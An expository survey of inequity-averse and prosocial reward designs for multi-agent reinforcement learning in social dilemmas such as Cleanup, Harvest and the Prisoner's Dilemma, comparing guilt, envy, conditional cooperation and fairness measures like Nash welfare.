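An agent with a shared reward earns the same no matter which agents get the apples. An inequity-averse reward depends on how the apples are divided, because it subtracts one penalty when the agent has less than others (envy, with weight α) and another when it has more (guilt, with weight β). In the one-round games, mutual cooperation became an equilibrium when the guilt weight was high enough. Envy only lowered the reward of an agent that cooperated alone, and it seemed likely to help only where agents could punish each other. Economists had already found something similar in people.

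### A model of human fairness and its critics

In the ultimatum game, the usual starting point, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, most proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders often rejected low offers. Both patterns held even when the sum was worth three months' income. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer.

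Envy explains why responders refuse low offers. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets 1 − 2s less than the proposer, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), while rejecting is worth 0. The responder accepts only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter for α = 0.5, a third for α = 1 and four ninths for α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt used the offers that people refused to choose a population in which 30% have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. They inferred from the offers that people made that about 40% have a β above 0.5.

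They then asked how the same population would behave in other games. In one market game, several responders compete for a single proposer's offer. An envious responder gains nothing by refusing a low offer if somebody else will take it, so one responder with no envy is enough to push the offer to zero. A group of five has an 83% chance of including a responder with no envy. In the experiment, 71% of players were accepting offers of zero by the final round.

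In a public goods game, each player can put money into a fund that pays every player a fixed amount, a, for each dollar in it. A player contributes only if a + β is at least 1 and few enough of the others free-ride. With four players and a = 0.5, a single free-rider is enough to stop everyone from contributing, so the model predicts very low contributions. Across the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of players gave nothing in the final round. In an experiment that let players pay to fine each other, about 80% gave everything they had. The model can also explain this result, because a player with enough guilt to contribute and enough envy to punish can credibly threaten to fine free-riders, and one such player may be enough to keep the whole group contributing.

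In the game without fines, envy discourages contributions because contributors dislike earning less than free-riders. When fines are available, the same dislike gives contributors a reason to punish free-riders, which encourages contributions.

Economists argued at length, and sometimes bitterly, over how well the model fits human behaviour. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used it as a case study in arguing that experimental economists should tighten their standards, a theme Shaked (2006) had already taken up in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*. Their main objection was that Fehr and Schmidt had not really derived their population from the ultimatum game data before applying it to other games, and so had not shown that one set of preferences explains all the results. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, answered that they had picked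 a population that fits, had never claimed it was the only one, and had described the test as crude at the time. Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the model by citing a wider body of experiments that support inequity aversion as a motive. Binmore and Shaked replied that neither response had disputed their facts.

Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain the results with social norms, which people bring into the laboratory and which the framing of a game triggers. Fehr and Schmidt object that, without a theory of which norm a game will trigger, norms can explain any result after the fact. The objection is fair, but it also applies in part to Fehr and Schmidt's own model. In the public goods game with fines, any level of contribution from nothing to everything can be an equilibrium of the model, so the level of contributions can neither confirm nor refute it.

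The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. According to Fehr and Schmidt, their critics accepted that people have social preferences and that the model predicts no worse than pure self-interest in the market games and in the public goods game without fines. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the model does not fully describe how people care about others. The dispute matters less for artificial agents, because a designer sets α and β instead of inferring them. But it does count against using the agents' behaviour to explain how humans cooperate, which was one of the aims of the researchers who built them.

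### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Both players in the ultimatum game receive their money at once, so it is obvious who is ahead, but agents in Cleanup or Harvest eat apples at different moments over 1,000 steps. Suppose two agents each eat an apple every ten steps, but never on the same step. If the reward compared only what they received on the current step, each would appear a full point ahead whenever it ate, just as it would if the other agent never ate. The guilt penalty would therefore reduce the value of every apple by the same amount, whoever was doing better overall.

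Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving each agent a trace, a running total of its rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

e_j(t) = γλ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is agent j's extrinsic reward on step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a setting that controls how fast the past fades. The inequity-averse reward for agent i then compares traces:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1)·Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1)·Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

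N is the number of agents, and both sums run over all agents other than i. The original guilt term has misprinted indices, so the form here follows *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026). Every agent sees all agents' traces at every step, which is easy to arrange in a simulation and much harder outside one.

With γλ = 0.95, a value chosen only for illustration, an apple adds 1 to the trace of the agent that eats it. About half of that remains after 14 steps and a tenth after 45. If the two agents take turns as above, the eater's trace rises only 0.56 above the other's, and the gap reverses five steps later. The eater's guilt penalty for each apple then totals about 2.6β. If the other agent never eats, the lead from each apple fades over many steps, and the penalty totals (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ...)β, or 20β. The trace therefore makes the penalty for an apple almost eight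 times as large when the other agent never eats as when the two take turns.

This is also why α and β have different effects here than in a one-round game. A penalty that applies once in the ultimatum game applies here on every step until the gap fades, so the weights have an effect up to 1/(1 − γλ) times as large. With γλ = 0.95, a β of 0.05 is enough to cancel the whole value of an apple when nobody else is eating, whereas a one-round game would require a β of 1. An α of 5 is only slightly higher than that of the most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's population, but an agent with this α that has nothing while a single rival keeps eating loses 100 points for each apple the rival eats. Using weights from experiments on people would therefore produce a very different agent from the one intended.

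The trace measures an agent's recent rewards rather than its total for the episode. An agent that ate a hundred apples early in the episode but none lately will not seem to be ahead, and an agent that has just spent fifty steps cleaning will seem to be behind even if it is about to eat many apples.

### What guilt and envy taught the agents

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five actor-critic agents on Cleanup and Harvest. An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how much reward to expect (the critic), and reinforces actions that turn out better than the estimate. The researchers ran 24 copies of each agent in separate copies of the game to gather experience faster. They compared inequity-averse agents with agents of the same kind trained only on their own apples and fines. They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

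They tested guilt and envy separately, and each helped mainly in one game:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement, if most of the group is guilty | small improvement, with all five agents guilty |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned a pattern in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than self-interested learners did. Guilt gives a fairly clear signal in this game because an agent that is eating while others go without can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. The agent does not have to predict that apples will stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

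But guilt affects only an agent that is ahead. If a guilty agent shares the river with four free-riders, it is never ahead of them while it cleans, so it gets no social reward for its work. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this more exactly with a simple model. Before any new apples have grown, a defector earns D and a cooperator earns a smaller amount C, whatever the others do. If a share x of a large group cooperates, the group's average is D − x(D − C). A guilty defector that compares itself with this average gets D − βx(D − C), which is less than C only if βx is greater than 1.

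The share of cooperators must therefore exceed 1/β before guilt makes it worthwhile to join them. With β = 2, more than half of the group must already be cooperating. A β below 1 is never enough, because in this short-run model a cooperator gives up points without yet helping anybody. Fehr and Schmidt thought such strong guilt implausible in people, but traces can give a small β the same effect. Early learning also matters in the model, because guilt can lead agents to cooperate if several others happen to do so at the start. Hughes and colleagues think this happens in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

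In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples uneaten, and guilt is a poor signal of when they should do so. Whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples are within reach, and this changes quickly. An agent may be slightly behind the others even when it is about to eat the last apple in a patch.

Envy worked much better in Harvest because agents could fine each other with a beam, and one envious agent was enough to keep the orchard productive. Unlike a self-interested agent, an envious one benefits immediately from fining an agent that is ahead, because the fine removes that agent's lead. The agents that get ahead are usually the ones eating fastest, so they tend to get fined while they are overharvesting. They learn to eat more slowly or avoid the agent that fines them, and either response leaves some apples uneaten.

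That account depends on the fines falling mostly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is likely, partly because agents that punish will avoid firing at each other for fear of retaliation, but the reward doesn't ensure it. An envious agent fires at any agent that is ahead, including a careful harvester in a rich patch.

In Cleanup, the same beam did not help. Fining an agent in the apple field makes standing there less attractive but does not make cleaning more attractive, so the agent could respond by going almost anywhere else. Envy also penalizes a lone cleaner the most, because it earns less than every agent eating the apples that its cleaning produces. Envy caused the same problem in Chicken, where it turned a game in which one player will cooperate even if the other defects into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

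Hughes and colleagues think both penalties work as an early warning. In Harvest, an agent gains a point as soon as it eats the last apple in a patch, but the resulting loss is spread over hundreds of later steps. Discounting shrinks this delayed loss, and the agent can hardly tell which of its many actions caused it. Inequality appears much sooner because an overharvesting agent pulls ahead right away, so a penalty on inequality arrives close to the action that causes the harm.

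A test of this explanation kept the penalties but delivered them late. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer increased the number of apples eaten in Harvest. This fits the early-warning account and shows that the agents were not just benefiting from a different overall scale of reward. It is weaker evidence that inequality in particular makes a good warning, since almost any reward is harder to learn from when it arrives late. A prompt penalty for eating where few apples remain might work as well or better, but the designer would have to know beforehand which behaviour was harmful, whereas inequity aversion uses the same formula in both games.

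Inequity aversion does not always help, though. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents on Cleanup and Harvest. In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs earned about 140 points per episode, compared with 120 for self-interested pairs. The inequity-averse pairs divided the apples more evenly, but mainly because the free-rider left some for its partner, and they did no more cleaning in total. In Harvest, they earned 430 points, compared with 490 for self-interested pairs.

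These two-agent games posed a weaker social dilemma than the five-agent versions. In all ten Cleanup runs, one member of each self-interested pair learned to clean, presumably because an agent with only one rival keeps a good part of what its work produces. In Harvest, the two agents' rewards were already nearly equal, so there was little inequality to indicate that an agent was doing damage. The poor results therefore do not contradict those of Hughes and colleagues, but they suggest that the benefit of inequity aversion depends on whether the agents doing the damage also earn more than the others.

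### What an envious agent will pay

Suppose there are two agents, and the one that is behind can pay c points to take 1 point from the other. Its own payoff falls by c and the gap narrows by 1 − c. Since it loses α for every point of the gap, it gains from the exchange when α(1 − c) is greater than c, which means

c < α/(1 + α)

At α = 1, an agent that is behind will give up as much as half a point to remove one point from the other agent. At α = 5, it will give up as much as 0.83, in which case the two agents lose 1.83 points between them and nobody receives anything. The limit approaches 1 as α grows but never reaches it, because giving up a full point to remove one would not narrow the gap. When the agents' rewards are compared using traces, the limit is closer to 1 for the same α. With γλ = 0.95, an agent with α = 5 acts as if its α were 100 and will give up as much as 0.99, provided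 that it stays behind throughout.

Firing the beam in Harvest takes far less of an agent's own reward than this. The agent loses 1 point and its target loses 50, a ratio of 0.02, so when the gap is large even an α of 0.03 makes firing worthwhile. But the beam always removes 50 points, however small the gap. Suppose two agents are compared over one round, and the one trailing by a single apple has α = 5 and no guilt. By firing, it loses 1 point but escapes an envy penalty of 5, so its inequity-averse reward rises by 4, while the two agents together lose 51 points, the value of 51 apples. With a little guilt, β = 0.05, the agent also incurs a penalty of 2.4 for its new 48-point lead, but firing still leaves it 1.6 points better off.

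Envy has a somewhat weaker effect in larger groups, because each rival accounts for only part of the comparison and an agent that gives up reward to fine one rival falls further behind all the others. With n agents, Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a single enforcer is c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α)), which reduces to the two-player limit when n = 2. For five agents and α = 5, the limit is 0.21. An agent that is level with three others and behind a fourth would still find the beam well worth using, and would fire once the fourth was about four points ahead.

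The experiments show the same waste on a larger scale. Groups with envious agents ate many more apples in Harvest, but the collective return also counts fines, which cancelled a very large part of the gain. Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient and compare it with laboratory experiments in which people also spend a great deal on punishing each other.

In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, punishment never has to be carried out, because everyone expects it and so nobody defects. Agents that learn by trial and error cannot reason their way to this equilibrium. They learn about the fines by being hit with the beam, and because they keep exploring, they are sometimes hit again later. The enforcer also keeps firing, because it always has a reason to fire at any agent that gets ahead, whether or not that agent learns from it, so the fines deter overharvesting only as a side effect.

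### Levelling down

According to the levelling-down objection in moral philosophy, if equality is valuable for its own sake, then making the better off worse off is good in one respect, even when it helps nobody. For example, a group in which everybody has nothing is perfectly equal. An envious reward, which penalizes an agent for having less than others, makes this a practical problem because the agent has an incentive to make those who are better off worse off.

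Hughes and colleagues showed this in three small games, in which two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In Take apples, the agent in the left room started with twice as many apples as the agent in the right room, who could press a button to destroy all the apples the left agent had not yet eaten. The right agent gained no apples by doing so. Envious agents still pressed the button, while self-interested agents did not.

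Fehr and Schmidt had predicted similar behaviour in people. In a variation on their market game, several proposers compete to make an offer to one responder, and the winner can then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. A proposer who has promised the responder most of the money may withdraw the offer just to make the outcome equal. An altruist would never do this, since it takes money from the responder, so Fehr and Schmidt suggested using the game to distinguish inequity aversion from altruism.

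Guilt had the opposite effect in the other two button games. In Give apples, the richer agent could press a button to add apples to the poorer agent's room without giving up any of its own. In Dictate apples, one agent started with all the apples and could press the button to send those it had not eaten to the other room. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than self-interested ones in both games, even though pressing it in Dictate apples could only reduce their own harvest.

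One possible reply to the objection is that the formula combines two separate concerns, and a designer can keep one without the other. Only the α term can raise an agent's reward when another agent loses points, so with α = 0 and β above 0, an agent has no reason to fire the beam at anyone for the sake of equality.

Dropping envy, however, also removes the policing that improved results in Harvest, where guilt alone achieved little, and leaves guilty agents that a selfish newcomer can exploit. Guilt can still lead an agent to lower its own reward, because an agent that is ahead can close the gap either by helping the others or by earning less. In a one-round game, an agent with β below 1 never chooses to earn less just to be equal. On traces with γλ = 0.95, that safeguard can fail once β passes 0.05, the value that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*,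 Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found that too much guilt can stop agents from eating at all, and that envious agents in Harvest fired at one another.

Another option is a reward that favours equality but never falls when somebody gains. Wei and colleagues built one from a formula that economists use for combining goods:

u = (a·r_self^ρ + (1 − a)·r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a measures selfishness, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary prosocial reward. As ρ falls, the reward depends increasingly on whichever agent has less. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, 4 points each gives a reward of 4, while 2 for the agent and 6 for its partner gives 3, although the total is the same. Destroying the partner's extra 4 points, which leaves both with 2, lowers the reward to 2. An envious agent with α = 1 would prefer this equal outcome, valuing it at 2 and the unequal one at −2.

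Wei and colleagues applied the formula to agents' expected future returns rather than a trace of past rewards, and tuned its two settings for each game. In the harder Cleanup, both agents learned to clean in nine runs out of ten, and the pair earned about 310 points per episode, more than twice as much as inequity-averse pairs. In Harvest they earned 720, compared with 430 for inequity-averse pairs.

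Concern for equality may not explain most of these agents' success. In both games the best agents had a = 0.3, so they gave their partner's points more than twice the weight of their own. When the researchers varied the settings one at a time in Cleanup, a lower a, which gives more weight to the partner's points, increased the total amount of cleaning. A lower ρ, which represents more concern for equality, had no significant effect on that total but divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, the researchers varied ρ in groups of five agents and found that it made little difference until it reached −10.

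Wei and colleagues say one drawback is that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. With this reward, an agent cannot gain from a fine just because the fine makes another agent poorer. Like a self-interested agent, it has a reason to punish only if the target is likely to behave better afterwards.

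## Exploitation and unfair division when agents differ

An agent with no reason to punish free-riders may be easy to exploit. Most of the experiments so far could not show this because every agent in a group had the same kind of reward. But a designer may control only one agent among several, and the others may be selfish, better at the task, or able to get more out of each apple.

### A prosocial agent with a selfish partner

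Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One agent has a prosocial weight of 0.5, so its reward is the average of both agents' points, and its partner is self-interested. Learning then goes as follows:

1. The prosocial agent learns to cooperate whatever its partner does, because its weight is above this game's threshold of 0.25.
2. The partner gets 3 points by cooperating with such an agent and 4 by defecting, so it learns to defect.
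3. The prosocial agent now gets no points at all, but its own reward is still 2, and defecting in return would lower it to 1. Further training therefore does not change its behaviour.

Guilt gives an agent more protection because it applies only when the agent is ahead. With a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, an agent cooperates if it expects its partner to cooperate more than half the time. Once a self-interested learner starts defecting every time, the guilty agent comes to expect this and defects too, so its losses are temporary. A partner that planned ahead could do better by defecting at random slightly less than half the time. The guilty agent would keep cooperating and earn about 1.5 points per round, while the partner earned about 3.5.

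In the Stag Hunt with the same four numbers, the same prosocial agent benefits, because a partner that meets a reliable hunter gets 4 points by joining it and only 3 by foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved this effect for generalized Stag Hunts. A guilty agent can benefit too, though less reliably. With a guilt weight of 0.5, it hunts if it is at least 29% confident that its partner will hunt, whereas a self-interested agent needs to be 50% confident.

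Whether generosity benefits an agent depends on how a selfish partner responds to a reliable cooperator. In games with greed, where defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it, the partner exploits the cooperator. Chicken is one such game, and a prosocial agent there ends up with 1 point while its partner gets 4. Two self-interested agents would also end up with unequal payoffs, but each would have a chance of getting the 4.

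### Conditional cooperation

An agent can avoid exploitation by making its cooperation depend on what its partner has done. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gets 4 points, then 0, then 3 again, so compared with cooperating throughout, it gains 1 point and then loses 3. Defecting leaves the partner worse off if it values points in the next round more than a third as much as points in the present one.

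Mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium without any change to the rewards if the agents' strategies depend on the history of play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this dependence on history as the only way to achieve that. In a Stag Hunt, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, it would not add a better equilibrium, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat is harder to apply in a game of many steps, where no single action means "defect". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version for such games. They first trained two policies through self-play, one with the sum of both players' rewards and one with each player's own reward. During a game, the agent then switches between them:

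1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of its partner's actions, it estimates how much more the partner will earn than if it had followed the cooperative policy. To do this, it simulates the rest of the game many times from each action and compares the partner's average rewards.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains and continues to cooperate while the total is below a threshold, which allows for errors in the estimates.
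4. Once the total passes the threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
5. It then clears the total and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

One of the test games was Coins, in which two players, each with their own colour, collect coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows how each strategy did with a copy of itself, how much worse it did than a defector when its partner was a defector, and how much its partner gained by cooperating instead of defecting.

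| Strategy | Points with a copy of itself | Points compared with a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Conditional cooperation | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only conditional cooperation made cooperating worthwhile for the partner. It also did so in a version of Pong where the player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2. The Grim strategy defects for the rest of the game once its partner departs from the expected action. Many different actions can be equally cooperative in a long game, so Grim punished harmless departures, and two Grim agents did no better together than two defectors. Judging the partner by the consequences of its actions avoided this problem.

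Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired fixed strategies with a new, self-interested agent in Coins. The agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with a conditional cooperator, and both then earned more. Even a designer who cares only about one agent's points could therefore choose conditional cooperation.

An agent that stops cooperating with partners who cheat needs several things that a fixed social reward does not provide. It must remember how its partner behaved, since the current screen does not show who cheated earlier. Agents with memory can still settle on mutual defection, which is why Lerer and Peysakhovich specified the switching rule themselves. The agent also needs a second policy that can hurt its partner, and a way to estimate what each action is worth to that partner. The simulations used for this estimate take a lot of computing at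 every decision. In a group, an agent that stops cooperating also hurts the other cooperators, not just the cheat.

A social reward is still useful here, because it trains the cooperative policy. The conditional rule only decides when to use that policy.

### Whether social preferences survive selection

Generous agents may gain more points than they give up, because their generosity can change how their partners behave. If selfish agents still outscore them, a process that keeps the highest scorers should eliminate social preferences. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, using pairs of learners that stayed together while they adapted to each other.

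Each learner's strategy gave its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner repeatedly tried small random changes to these probabilities. A selfish learner kept a change if it raised its own payoff. A learner using the alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, mostly kept changes that raised the total payoff when the two players' payoffs were close, and mostly kept changes that narrowed the gap when they were far apart.

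In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lost a player 1 point and gave its partner 2, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Replacing one selfish learner with a fairness-mediated one led most pairs to cooperate. If both begin by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-mediated learner tries to raise the total by cooperating occasionally. If it does so mainly after its partner has cooperated, the partner earns more by cooperating. Because the learner also aims for fairness, it avoids giving too much away in the meantime.

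Learners had to aim for both a high total payoff and fairness. Those that aimed only for a high total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish partners exploited them. Optimizing only for fairness led to equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful learning rule spread through a population. When they compared payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. When they compared them after about 60 steps, fairness-mediated learning drove selfish learning to extinction, even if only one learner in a thousand used it at first. Fairness-mediated learning also took over in the Stag Hunt and in some versions of Chicken, including the one with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Selfish learning could survive in versions of Chicken where taking turns at defecting earns more than steady cooperation. Selfish pairs in those versions already reach a high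 total payoff, and although they may divide it unfairly, selection in this model depends only on the average payoff.

Human behaviour in an earlier experiment also fits the fairness-mediated rule better. People played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Cooperating in every round earned them the most money against both programs, but one program was generous and the other was extortionate, taking a much larger share. People cooperated about 31% of the time at first. Cooperation rose to 85% with the generous program and stayed at about a third with the extortionate one.

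These results do not show that any fixed prosocial weight would survive. The winning rule's priorities depended on the payoff gap, and the main contest was against only one other rule. The pairs also stayed together, so a learner could benefit from teaching its partner to cooperate.

Social preferences did worse when agents kept changing partners. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved social rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, drawing groups of five from a population of 50. A small neural network turned every agent's recent rewards into a social reward. The agents learned by reinforcement while evolution slowly adjusted these networks.

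When each agent had its own network and evolution favoured the agents with the highest individual returns, the networks became selfish. In Cleanup, groups did no better than agents without a social reward, which earned about 0. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. A generous agent in a randomly chosen group helps the other members, including its competitors.

Wang and colleagues restored cooperation in two ways. The first was to group agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative, which worked only if the agents also had an evolving social reward. The second was to give all five agents in an episode the same reward network and select that network by the group's total return, while still selecting policies by individual return. Groups using the second method did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, even with random partners.

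The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, finding other agents' rewards rewarding seemed to be enough. In Harvest, the network developed two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think helped it discourage overharvesting. Designers who choose agents by their individual scores may remove the preferences that make the group productive.

### Reciprocity from uncertain relationships

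A designer could also use social rewards in training and remove them afterwards. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) did this by splitting the agents into new random groups in every episode, with group members sharing rewards in random proportions. Each agent received only a noisy reading of these proportions and a measure of how unreliable the reading was. When an agent could not tell from this whether another was in its group, it had to judge by what the other did.

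Baker tested the agents in the original games, where each received only its own reward and knew this for certain. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained only on their own rewards defected against each other. Agents trained with uncertain relationships mostly cooperated with each other, but defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Greater uncertainty in training made this reciprocity appear sooner. It never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew exactly who their teammates were, since they had little reason to watch for defection.

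When three agents took turns playing, some also learned by watching. They treated a player according to how it had behaved towards others, even if they had never played against it. This use of reputation was less reliable. In a longer test, agents cooperated more with a partner they already knew to be cooperative than with a defector, but far from perfectly.

Agents sometimes cooperated with only part of the group. In a survival game called Oasis, there was enough food for only two of the three agents. Two of them often formed an alliance and kept the third away, and a single agent sometimes suffered up to 90% of an episode's deaths. The three agents' average reward was higher than that of selfishly trained agents, whose deaths were spread more evenly.

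These agents kept cooperating after the social reward was removed, but Baker did not train them further on selfish rewards. The experiment therefore does not show whether their reciprocity would survive that training.

### Agents that can earn more or need less

Comparing agents' rewards can also cause exploitation if the agents differ in what they can earn. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, the second of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The table shows their payoffs as negative years in prison.

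| Outcome | First prisoner | Second prisoner | Rescaled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Only the first cooperates | −3 | −5 | 0 and 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 0 | −8 | 1 and 0 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

The second prisoner is behind in every outcome, even when it defects against a cooperator. Defecting always shortens its sentence by one year and narrows the gap by three, so envy increases its incentive to defect from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first prisoner is always ahead, and cooperating lengthens its sentence by one year but narrows its lead by three. With a guilt weight above one third, it cooperates even with a partner that always defects, so it loses the protection that guilt offered in the symmetric game. The first prisoner then serves three years and the second five, a total of eight, compared with seven under mutual cooperation.

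Demir and colleagues' remedy is to compare each agent's results with its own range of possible results. The last column sets each prisoner's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Mutual cooperation now counts as equal, so it brings neither envy nor guilt, while a lone defector counts as ahead. In longer games, they rescale each agent's trace of recent rewards in the same way:

ê = (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min)

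Here e is the current trace, and e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest values the agent's own trace has reached. They also gave a stronger social reward to agents with more influence over the game, and had agents rely on information from others within view instead of seeing everyone's rewards.

They tested these changes in Coins and in a ten-agent version of Harvest, running each method ten times. In one pair of experiments, half the agents earned 1.5 points per item and the other half earned 0.5. In Coins, a high earner also lost 3 points when another agent took its coin, while a low earner lost 1.

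In Coins, ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high earner in particular kept taking the other agent's coins. With the changes, both agents learned to collect only their own. In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. When agents had a social value orientation of 45°, high and low earners fired their beams about equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game, which suggests that low earners were targeting them to reduce the gap. With the changes, this difference disappeared and both types harvested more sustainably.

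The changes also helped when agents earned the same per item but had different abilities, such as a wider beam in Harvest. The comparisons tested the changes together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Demir and colleagues chose the strength of each type's social reward by hand. In Coins, they multiplied the usual envy and guilt weights by 4 for the low earner and by 12 for the high earner. Some increase was probably necessary because rescaling makes the gaps smaller, but a designer would have to find suitable values for each new game.

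Rescaling also takes each agent's range as given. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples will have a low maximum, so a few apples may make it look well off. The method works best if ranges reflect differences in ability rather than earlier mistreatment.

### Altruism and fairness over future returns

Agents with the same abilities can still end up in unequal roles, for instance when one cleans and another eats. Wei and colleagues' combined reward discourages this. It is based on expected future returns, so an agent that has been cleaning does not count as poor if it is about to eat.

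They also compared it with a shared reward. The table gives fuller results for the harder, two-agent version of Cleanup. Both measures of evenness run from 0, when one agent has all the points or does all the cleaning, to 1, when the points or cleaning are split equally.

| Reward | Points per episode | Evenness of points | Cleaning actions per episode | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
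| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 300 | 0.74 |
| Shared | 180 | 0.06 | 280 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 0.60 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Self-interested | 120 | 0.34 | 180 | 0 |

Agents with a shared reward cleaned almost as much as those with the combined reward, but one agent did all the cleaning in every run and its partner ate nearly all the apples. The pair also got fewer points for each cleaning action.

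The shared reward is a special case of Wei and colleagues' formula, with equal weights (a = 0.5) and no concern for equality (ρ = 1). For this game they used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If a pair earns 180 points, the shared reward gives each agent 90 however they divide the points. The combined reward also gives each agent 90 if they split the points equally, but if one agent takes everything, its reward is only about 0.4 and its partner's is about 30. The agent that eats everything therefore has a strong reason to let its partner eat and to do some of the cleaning itself.

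In Harvest, agents trained with the shared reward earned 580 points, fewer than with the combined reward but more than with inequity aversion. This result is less certain because each method had only one random seed. Wei and colleagues did not test agents that differed in ability or in how much they earned per apple.

### Measuring who does the work

The collective return would not show that one agent did all the cleaning. It can even rise when one agent exploits another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing one of two self-interested agents with a prosocial one raises the total from 2 points to 4, but the selfish partner gets all 4.

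Unfair division also occurs in larger groups. In *D3C* (2020), groups of five agents trained to maximise their total return in Cleanup always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. Agents trained with the paper's method, which mixes their objectives, took turns, and all earned some reward.

Nash welfare is a measure that distinguishes such groups. It is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which means multiplying the n returns together and taking the nth root:

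Nash welfare = (R₁ × R₂ × ... × Rₙ)^(1/n)

If five agents earn 300 points each, their collective return is 1,500 and their Nash welfare is 300. If three earn 500 each and two earn nothing, the collective return is still 1,500, but Nash welfare falls to 0. Nash welfare is also low when all agents are equally poor, unlike a pure measure of equality.

Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before multiplying and subtract 1 at the end, so that a single zero return does not reduce the whole score to zero. With this change, the unequal group scores about 41. In their Clean Up experiments, the most productive group collected 1,530 apples, about 300 per agent, but its Nash welfare was only 70 because the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. They average each agent's return over many episodes before calculating Nash welfare, so agents that take turns cleaning do not count as unequal.

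Nash welfare is harder to apply when returns are negative. In Escape Room with five agents, three must each lose 1 point at the lever so that the other two can earn 10 each. Mohamed and colleagues add 5 points to every return in this game to make them all positive. The group's Nash welfare is then about 7.0 if the same three agents always pull the lever and 8.4 if everyone takes turns. The difference is small partly because the added points make the agents look more equal, so scores from games with different adjustments are not comparable. Nash welfare also measures what agents receive rather than how hard they work, so it would not detect that one agent does most of the cleaning if that agent still eats its share.

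When agents value apples differently, which division looks best depends on the measure. Suppose two agents share 300 apples, and an apple is worth 2 points to the first and 1 to the second. The collective return is highest if the first agent gets every apple. Their returns are equal if the first gets 100. Nash welfare, in its simple form, is highest if each gets 150, because doubling the value of one agent's apples multiplies Nash welfare by the same factor for every division, so the best division doesn't change.

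Mohamed and colleagues tried a similar case in Clean Up, with two of the five agents valuing apples at 2 points each. Whichever social reward the group had, these two ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return.

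## Judging how well others are doing without seeing their rewards

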